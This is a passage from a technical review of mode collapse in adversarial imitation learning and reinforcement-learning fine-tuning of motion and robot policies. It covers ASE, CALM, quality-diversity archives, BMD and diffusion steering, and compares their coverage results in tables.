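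The code $c$ is a random point on the surface of a sphere. Apart from a constant, the information reward $\log Q$ is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the true code and the predicted code, so a prediction that is 20 degrees off still gets 94% of the maximum. The code changes during an episode, so the policy learns to switch between behaviours.

ASE also has a diversity loss, which compares the policy's actions under two random codes in the same state:

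$$\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,c_1)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s,c_2)\big)}{d(c_1,c_2)} - 1\right)^2$$

The distance $d$ runs from 0 for identical codes to 1 for opposite ones. Because the policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, the loss for two opposite codes is zero when their average actions lie 1.4 standard deviations apart. The loss therefore penalises a policy that ignores the code, but any difference in action of the right size reduces the loss to zero, whether or not it corresponds to a difference between clips.

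To measure coverage, Peng and colleagues ran the policy 1,000 times with random codes. For each transition, they found the clip containing the most similar transition, then assigned the whole trajectory to the clip with the most matches. If the policy used all 187 clips equally often, about one clip would have no trajectory assigned to it by chance, so 1,000 runs are enough to reveal a serious loss of coverage.

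ASE's trajectories were spread fairly evenly over the clips. When it was trained without the information term and the diversity loss, a large share of its trajectories matched a single clip of the character standing idle. This is mode dropping on a large scale, and the two terms clearly reduced it. It is less clear how many clips ASE kept, because the published plot shows only the 50 most frequently matched. The measure also assigns every trajectory to some clip, however poor the resemblance, so it does not test how well the character performs the motions.

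Later tests separate the effects of the two terms, which the coverage plot does not. In a second stage, Peng and colleagues froze the policy and trained another policy to solve tasks by choosing the frozen policy's codes. The table gives the reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Neither term | Diversity loss only | Information term only | Both (ASE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with the sword | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
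| Move at a target speed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walk one way, face another | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Go to a place | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Knock over a target | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Most of the benefit came from the information term. The diversity loss on its own more than doubled the reward for knocking over a target, but it added little once the information term was present. These scores show that the codes gave useful control over the body, but they are only indirect evidence of how many clips the policy retained.

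Another test changed the code halfway through each run and recorded which clips the character moved from and to. ASE produced about 10% of all possible transitions between clips, and the versions without the two terms produced far fewer. The 10% probably refers only to the 50 clips in the plot, since about 1,000 runs could show at most 3% of the nearly 35,000 ordered pairs in the full library of 187 clips.

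Peng and colleagues conclude that ASE is still prone to mode collapse and cannot capture the full variety of a large library. We would expect this from the theory, because coverage still depends on a discriminator that does not receive the code, and dropping one of 187 equally common clips raises the JS divergence by only 0.002 nats.

### Encoding each clip

*CALM* (Tessler, Kasten and colleagues, 2023) replaces random codes with codes computed from the clips, as VAE-GAIL does. Each round of training picks a random two-second piece of motion $M$, and an encoder turns it into a code $c = E(M)$. Both the policy and the discriminator receive the code, so training minimises a separate divergence for each piece, as in VAE-GAIL. If the policy drops one of 187 equally common clips, the average divergence still rises by only 0.004, but the divergence under that clip's code is at its maximum of 0.693.

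This protection fails if different movements share a code. VAE-GAIL relies on its decoders to keep codes apart. CALM trains the encoder together with the policy, without a separate reconstruction stage, and adds two losses. One pulls together the codes of overlapping pieces from the same recording. The other pushes the codes of randomly chosen pieces apart:

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{M,M'}\Big[\exp\big(-2\,\lVert E(M)-E(M')\rVert^2\big)\Big]$$

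The codes again lie on a sphere of radius 1. The loss would be 0 if every piece had the same code and −4 if the codes of different pieces were at right angles, so training discourages the encoder from giving different pieces the same code. Spreading the codes over the sphere should also leave fewer gaps where a random code is unlike any seen in training, which are a weakness of VAE-GAIL. But the loss pushes apart the codes for two recordings of the same walk much as it does those for a walk and a kick, so different codes do not necessarily represent different strategies.

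Tessler and colleagues argue that ASE needs its diversity loss because mutual information alone is not enough to prevent collapse. They also say that ASE's predictor maps movements to codes imprecisely, so the same code does not reliably produce similar movements and a user cannot easily find the code for a particular clip. These criticisms come partly from ASE's own developers, since Peng and Guo worked on both methods.

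CASSI, another method from 2023, learns from unlabelled mixtures of motions. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* groups it with ASE and CALM as methods that maximise mutual information between codes and behaviour. This describes ASE better than CALM, whose adversarial objective has no mutual information term and ties codes to behaviour through the discriminator.

### Tracking each clip

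The same survey attributes mode collapse to discriminators that treat resemblance to a single example as resemblance to the whole distribution. The best possible discriminator would not do this, so the explanation applies to discriminators that are poorly trained or lag behind the policy.

Tracking methods do not use a discriminator. In DeepMimic (2018), the reward at each moment depends on how close the character's pose is to the clip's pose at the same point. When there are several clips, the policy also receives a label that identifies the current one. A policy that cannot perform a clip receives little reward whenever that clip's label comes up, so it cannot do well by performing a common clip in place of a rare one. A drawback, according to the survey, is that the labels carry no information about which clips are alike, so the policy learns each in isolation and switches between them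 abruptly. Newer tracking methods give the policy the target poses or a compact learned description of the movement.

Peng and colleagues compared AMP with tracking on 20 movements, training a separate policy for each one. Tracking had the lower average pose error on 18 of them. On a front flip, the AMP character shuffled forwards to avoid falling instead of flipping. The policy had only one clip to imitate, so competition from other clips cannot explain this failure. An adversarial learner can evidently also lose a behaviour because it is difficult, which may be why the humanoid of Hausman and colleagues did nothing but balance when trained without an information term. The tracking policy also had its largest error on the front flip (0.28 metres, against 0.43 for AMP), so tracking a clip does not guarantee that a policy will reproduce it well.

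The survey favours neither approach. Tracking reproduces detail well but adapts poorly when a task requires departing from the recording, while adversarial methods adapt more easily but can lose behaviours and detail. The survey argues that success with large libraries depends mainly on how well a method represents the movements, and that poor representations also cause problems for tracking. If the only goal is to keep every recorded behaviour, tracking has an advantage because each clip has its own target from the start.

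### An archive instead of codes

Quality-diversity imitation trains many separate policies and stores them in an archive, a grid indexed by measured features of behaviour. For a two-legged body, the features might be the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. With 50 intervals per foot, the grid has 2,500 cells. The algorithm measures each new policy and stores it if its cell is empty or contains a worse policy. A policy that hops on the left leg and one that hops on the right fall into different cells, so neither can replace the other.

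Because the archive stores policies in separate cells, it keeps a policy for hopping on the left leg even if later training produces only hopping on the right. But the search must first find a policy for each cell. A reward learned from a few demonstrations is high only for behaviour similar to them, so new policies tend to fall into the same cells.

Two 2025 studies addressed this problem with different bonuses. Both used four demonstrations per task, taken from the 500 best policies in an archive trained on the true reward and chosen to be as different from each other as possible.

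Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*, gave the discriminator the measured features along with the state and action, so that its reward could differ between regions of the grid. They replaced the ordinary discriminator with a Wasserstein critic that takes this input after an autoencoder has compressed it. They also added a bonus of $1/(1+p)$ at each step, where $p$ is the current cell's share of all visits in a second grid, which records features of single steps. The bonus is 0.53 for a cell with 90% of the visits and 0.99 for a cell with 1%.

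Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, kept GAIL's discriminator and added a bonus based on the whole episode, which they call extrinsic behavioural curiosity (EBC). If an episode's features fall in an empty cell of the archive, every step earns a bonus of 2 on top of GAIL's reward. Once the cell is full, the bonus disappears and training there concentrates on performance.

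Each table cell gives the share of the archive that contains a policy, followed by those policies' average true reward. The figures for GAIL and for training on the true reward come from Wan and colleagues, and all are averages over three runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 67.8% / 1,165 | 69.3% / 1,425 | 82.3% / 924 |
| Wasserstein method (Yu and colleagues) | 98.3% / 1,547 | 87.4% / 1,407 | 75.1% / 3,447 |
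| GAIL with EBC (Wan and colleagues) | 98.1% / 1,074 | 91.5% / 1,493 | 98.0% / 2,166 |
| True reward, no imitation | 94.7% / 2,764 | 77.9% / 1,882 | 62.1% / 4,700 |

EBC raised GAIL's coverage on all three tasks. The Wasserstein method raised it on two and lowered it on Humanoid, but its Humanoid policies scored nearly four times as high on average as GAIL's. Yu and colleagues show a GAIL archive for Humanoid that is almost full but contains mostly poor policies. Coverage can therefore be misleading here, just as entropy was for the Ant in Choi and colleagues' tests.

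The Wasserstein method worked best with both the bonus and the measured features. On Walker2d, coverage was 87% with both, 74% with the bonus alone, 72% with the features alone and 73% with neither. EBC's benefit depended on the features that indexed the archive. It raised coverage from 53% to 96% when the archive was indexed by the directions a humanoid faced, but only from 75.8% to 77.3% when it was indexed by the contact time of each foot of a four-legged Ant.

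### Why a full archive is not mode recovery

Four demonstrations can occupy at most four of the 2,500 cells, so an archive with 98% coverage consists almost entirely of behaviours that no demonstration showed. The four demonstrated behaviours could still all be missing from it, since about 50 cells are empty. Even the archive trained on the true reward filled only 62% of the Humanoid grid, so EBC went well beyond the repertoire from which the demonstrations came.

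Wan and colleagues also varied the demonstrations for Humanoid, and their results confirm that coverage hardly depends on them. GAIL with EBC filled 97.0% of the archive with ten demonstrations, 98.7% with one, and 98.1% with four selected for high reward instead of variety. A measure of mode recovery should change with the number of demonstrated strategies. A test of mode recovery would compare the policy in each demonstrated cell with the demonstration for that cell.

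The two studies also used the true reward, which an imitator normally lacks. They used the learned reward to guide training, but the true reward to decide which policy each cell kept. When Wan and colleagues used the learned reward for both in preliminary experiments, performance fell considerably because errors in that reward accumulate in the archive.

Extra behaviours help if the aim is a robot that can adapt, but they would be errors in a simulation of how people drive. Wan and colleagues tested archives of policies on humanoids that had to jump hurdles or walk with a weakened knee motor. They picked the best stored policy for each situation, without retraining. The archives built with EBC performed at least as well as those built with GAIL.

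An archive can also lose a strategy that the expert demonstrated. Each cell keeps one policy, so when two strategies have the same measured features, the archive keeps only the one that scores higher. For example, if a driving archive measured only average speed and distance to the car ahead, a pass on the left and an otherwise identical pass on the right would share a cell, and one of them would be deleted. To keep both, whoever designs the archive has to know beforehand which differences matter and choose features that capture them.

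## Whether reinforcement learning alone causes collapse

GAIL combines a discriminator, reinforcement learning and a policy whose action distribution usually has a single peak in each state. When it loses a strategy, any of the three could be the cause. One way to isolate reinforcement learning is to replace the discriminator with a fixed reward for completing the task, and the single-peaked policy with a diffusion or flow policy, which can have several peaks. If strategies still disappear, reinforcement learning can remove them without a discriminator or a single-peaked policy.

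### Turning noise into actions

A flow policy draws a random starting point from a bell curve and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action. Training takes a recorded action $a$ and a random starting point $u$, and picks a point on the line between them, $a_t = (1-t)u + ta$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. From that point, a network $v$ learns to predict the direction of travel, $a-u$, by minimising

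$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(a_t,t,s) - (a-u)\rVert^2$$

Squared error still produces an average, but only over the actions that the point could be heading for. If the recorded turns are −1 and +1 equally often, a point already on the left is more likely to be heading for −1, so the predicted direction moves it further left. Starting points below zero end at −1, and those above zero end at +1. A diffusion policy learns to remove noise that was added to recorded actions during training, and it acts by turning pure noise into an action over several denoising steps. In both cases, the starting noise can select the action much as a latent code would. But the policy draws new noise for each action or short sequence of actions, so the noise does not keep the car to one side for a whole trajectory.

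*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* tested both kinds of policy after supervised training on four navigation tasks, one with 2 routes, one with 4 and two with 16. Both covered at least 95% of the routes on every task, but they succeeded in only 41% to 49% of runs on the two tasks with 16 routes.

The paper relates these failures to how steeply the action changes with the noise. Let $N$ be the number of strategies to which the policy gives a probability above $\tau$, $\Delta$ the smallest gap between strategies, $L$ the largest change in the action per unit of noise, and $B$ the probability of an action that belongs to no strategy. Then

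$$L\,B \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ are the density and quantile function of the standard normal distribution. A smooth policy therefore has to give up strategies or produce invalid actions. Suppose a car clears an obstacle if it steers beyond 0.5 on either side, so the gap is 1. A policy that uses both sides equally crashes at least 38% of the time if $L$ is 1, and at least 4% of the time if $L$ is 10. In the experiments, the flow policy's steepness relative to the gap was 7.9 and 17.7 on the two easier tasks, and 2.6 and 1.7 on the harder ones. On the harder tasks, about half of the noise values between those for different routes led to invalid trajectories.

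Supervised training can also lose strategies before any reinforcement learning. The diffusion policy that nearly always turned the T-shaped block the same way is an example. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) attributes this loss to training data in which each observation usually appears with only one strategy, so a policy that memorises the data learns one strategy per observation.

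Standard robot benchmarks would rarely reveal a loss of strategies. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* estimated the number of distinct strategies per situation in five of them and found averages between 1.0 and 1.2. Testing whether reinforcement learning causes collapse therefore requires tasks with several known strategies, and a check that the policy has those strategies before reinforcement learning begins.

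### Adding a task reward

*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* meets both requirements on most of its tasks. It trains a diffusion policy on demonstrations, then improves it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler algorithm related to the one in GAIL, using a reward that depends only on the task. The paper compares three ways of fine-tuning: changing the diffusion policy's weights, adding a learned correction to its actions, and learning which noise to feed it to steer its actions. The last two leave the original policy frozen.

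The simplest task has four goals on a plane. The demonstrations lead to all four, and during fine-tuning the rewarded goals are rotated around the centre by 22.5 or 45 degrees. In Reach, a robot arm can pass an obstacle on either side. In Lift, it can raise a peg from either end, and in Avoid, it can take 24 routes between obstacles. A four-legged robot walks to one of four goals, and a kitchen robot completes three of four jobs in any order, which gives 24 possible sequences.

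To preserve the strategies, the paper's method, BMD, adds a latent code $c$. A steering policy receives the state and the code and chooses the noise, which the diffusion policy turns into an action. The code stays fixed for the whole episode, so it supplies the consistency that fresh noise lacks. A predictor $Q$ guesses the code from the states visited, and the reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big[\log Q(c \mid s) - \log p(c)\big]$$

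The second term is InfoGAIL's information bound without the action. BMD uses only this term for the first 200 rounds, so that the codes can separate before the task reward favours any of them. Episodes also start short and grow longer, because it is easier to keep a code recognisable over a few steps.

The table gives the number of strategies that the policy carried out with at least 80% success, averaged over three training runs. The first figure is for the task reward alone and the second for BMD.

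| Task | Strategies | Changing the weights | Correcting the actions | Steering the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals moved by 22.5° | 4 | 2.33 → 4.00 | 4.00 → 4.00 | 1.00 → 1.33 |
| Goals moved by 45° | 4 | 1.67 → 3.00 | 2.00 → 4.00 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Reach | 2 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Lift | 2 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 2.00 | 0.67 → 1.67 |
| Avoid | 24 | 6.33 → 9.67 | 1.00 → 7.33 | 2.00 → 10.00 |
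| Four-legged robot | 4 | 1.33 | 3.67 | 1.00 → 3.67 |
| Kitchen | 24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 → 2.33 |

The Avoid task gives the clearest evidence of collapse. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 94% of runs and had mastered 20 of the 24 routes. Learning a correction raised success to 98% but reduced the number of routes to one. The paper suggests that the reward favoured shorter routes. On the Lift task, the original policy used both ends of the peg about equally but succeeded only 14% of the time. With a correction, it always succeeded but used only one end.

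Unequal rewards cannot explain every case of collapse. The four goals on the plane all gave the same reward, yet steering kept only one and changing the weights kept about two. Collapse also does not always happen. On Reach, all three methods kept both sides. The kitchen results are harder to interpret because the original policy never completed three jobs, so there were no full sequences that fine-tuning could have eliminated.

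### What the code preserved

BMD helped in most of the comparisons, but it did not fully prevent collapse. On Avoid, the policy kept at most half of the routes it had mastered beforehand. On Lift, BMD made no difference when fine-tuning changed the weights. In the kitchen, it lowered the success rate from 99% to 82%. With the four-legged robot, two of the three runs kept all four goals, but in the third, two codes led to the same goal and one goal was lost. With either of two other bonuses, one for entropy and one for exploration, the steering policy still led this robot to a single goal.

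The information term seems less likely to produce new strategies in BMD than in GAIL. Using four codes, the paper measured the information between code and states for frozen policies trained on one, two and four goals, and got 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 nats. By contrast, when Hausman and colleagues trained an arm with a spare code, it learned a second route to its only target. BMD's codes can only select behaviours that the frozen policy already produces, and the predictor receives no actions and slightly blurred states, so tiny differences help it little.

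The predictor has to keep learning as the policy changes. When the researchers froze the predictor and the steering policy during fine-tuning, success on Lift fell to zero because the arm reached states that the predictor had not been trained on. The code mattered less after training. When ordinary random noise replaced the steering policy, the corrected policy still lifted the peg from both ends, with an average success rate of 94%.

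In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) kept strategies apart without an information reward during reinforcement learning. They used a VAE to assign one of three codes to each part of the human demonstrations, used behavior cloning to train a policy that receives the code, and then trained that policy further with PPO on a reward for success. A policy without codes settled on one dominant way of doing each task. The average distance between trajectories was 10.5 without codes and 26.4 with them.

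They attribute this to each code starting with its own strategy and mostly earning rewards for that strategy. They prove that other strategies have little influence on a code's updates if failed trajectories lie between the strategies and training keeps each code's policy close to its starting point. This resembles the argument for VAE-GAIL, but without a discriminator. The evidence against reinforcement learning is weaker here than on Avoid because the comparison covers only the finished policies, and cloning without codes may have blended or dropped some strategies before reinforcement learning began.

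### Larger updates, fewer goals

Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, varied how far reinforcement learning could move a policy. Their test also has four equally rewarding goals, one in each corner of a square, and a frozen diffusion policy that reaches all of them. A small network shifts the policy's noise from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon + h(s,\epsilon)$ and learns to increase the reward subject to

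$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(s,\epsilon)\rVert^2 \le \delta$$

A penalty enforces the limit, growing when the average squared shift exceeds $\delta$ and shrinking when it falls below. With $\delta$ at 0.01 or 0.05, the policy still reached several goals, but at 0.1 it reached only one. It also reached only one when steered without this limit, and it reached some of the four goals when training changed the diffusion policy's weights.

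The shifts accumulate over an episode, so even a small limit per step can permit collapse. Half the average squared shift approximates the KL divergence between the shifted and the original noise. Over 20 steps, the three limits therefore allow a total divergence of about 0.1, 0.5 and 1 nat. If the goals are equally common at first, one goal's share can then rise to at most about 45%, 73% and 91%. This calculation is rough, but it fits the outcome.

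Choosing the limit involves a trade-off between diversity and performance. In a version of the Avoid task, small limits preserved many routes, while a limit of 0.3 gave a higher success rate but preserved fewer routes. For most of their main benchmarks, Simsir and Oguz used a limit of 0.35, well above the value that left only one goal in the small test. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the benchmark scores are not evidence that the method kept every strategy on those tasks.

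### Why a task reward is different from a discriminator

Together, these experiments show that reinforcement learning can cause collapse on its own. It removed strategies from policies that already had them, even though there was no discriminator and the policies were not limited to a single peak, so they could represent more than one strategy.

Collapse under a task reward does not establish that reinforcement learning causes GAIL's failures, because a task reward has no penalty for a missing strategy. Suppose passing on the left earns 1 and passing on the right earns 0.9. If $x$ is the probability of passing on the left, the average policy gradient is $0.1\,x(1-x)$ towards the left, which is positive for any $x$ between 0 and 1. Always passing on the left is the correct solution for this reward. If both sides earn the same, the average gradient is zero, so nothing restores a side that the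 policy has dropped by chance.

GAIL's reward, by contrast, rises for a side that the policy takes too rarely, but this helps only while the policy still sometimes takes that side. This might have preserved some of the routes on Avoid.

The fine-tuned policies also usually started with several strategies, whereas GAIL often has to learn them from scratch or from a cloned policy that has already blended them. Reinforcement learning with a discriminator can preserve strategies if another loss ties them to codes, as SOG-GAIL's cloning loss did.

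A fixed reward need not lead to collapse either, if training also penalises departures from the original policy. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) applies this idea to flow models. It trains a discriminator once, to separate real data from the original model's samples, and uses the discriminator's output as a fixed reward. Suppose the original policy passes on the left 90% of the time and the expert 50%. The reward $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ is then −0.59 on the left and 1.61 on the right. A policy that maximised only this reward would always pass on the right. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy has probabilities proportional to $0.9e^{-0.59}$ on the left and $0.1e^{1.61}$ on the right. These are equal, so the policy passes on each side half the time, as the expert does.

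### Adversarial training with diffusion and flow policies

A more direct test would keep the discriminator and change only how the policy learns from it. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) does nearly this with a flow model that generates images. One version passes the discriminator's gradient back into the generator, as a GAN does. The other uses only a score for each image, $-\log(1-D)$, and a policy gradient, as GAIL does. The policy-gradient version improved faster but collapsed during longer training, while the GAN-style version remained stable.

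This suggests that the reinforcement-learning step is the cause even when a discriminator is present. But the two versions differed in other ways, such as a KL penalty in the policy-gradient version. The benchmarks measured image quality and faithfulness to the prompt, not which kinds of image disappeared. The training data also contained only one image per prompt, so there were no alternatives to recover for a given prompt.

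In robotics, researchers often use the more expressive model outside the policy. According to *FM-IRL* (2025), *DRAIL* uses a diffusion model as the discriminator. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a flow model both as the discriminator and as a teacher that proposes actions, but they still control the robot with a Gaussian policy. They avoid training a flow policy directly because each action takes many steps to generate and its probability, which policy gradients need, is hard to compute. They train the Gaussian policy to match the teacher's proposals by minimising squared error, which encourages it to blend different actions, as in behaviour cloning.

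The closest test of mode recovery is DPAIL, a diffusion policy that Choi and colleagues trained adversarially without a latent code. It kept several strategies on tasks where GAIL almost always followed one, so an expressive policy trained with a discriminator does not necessarily collapse. But DPAIL differs from GAIL in both its policy and its training procedure, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference preserved the strategies. Separating the two would require fine-tuning the same diffusion policy with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, once on a task reward and once on a discriminator's reward, and counting the strategies that remain.
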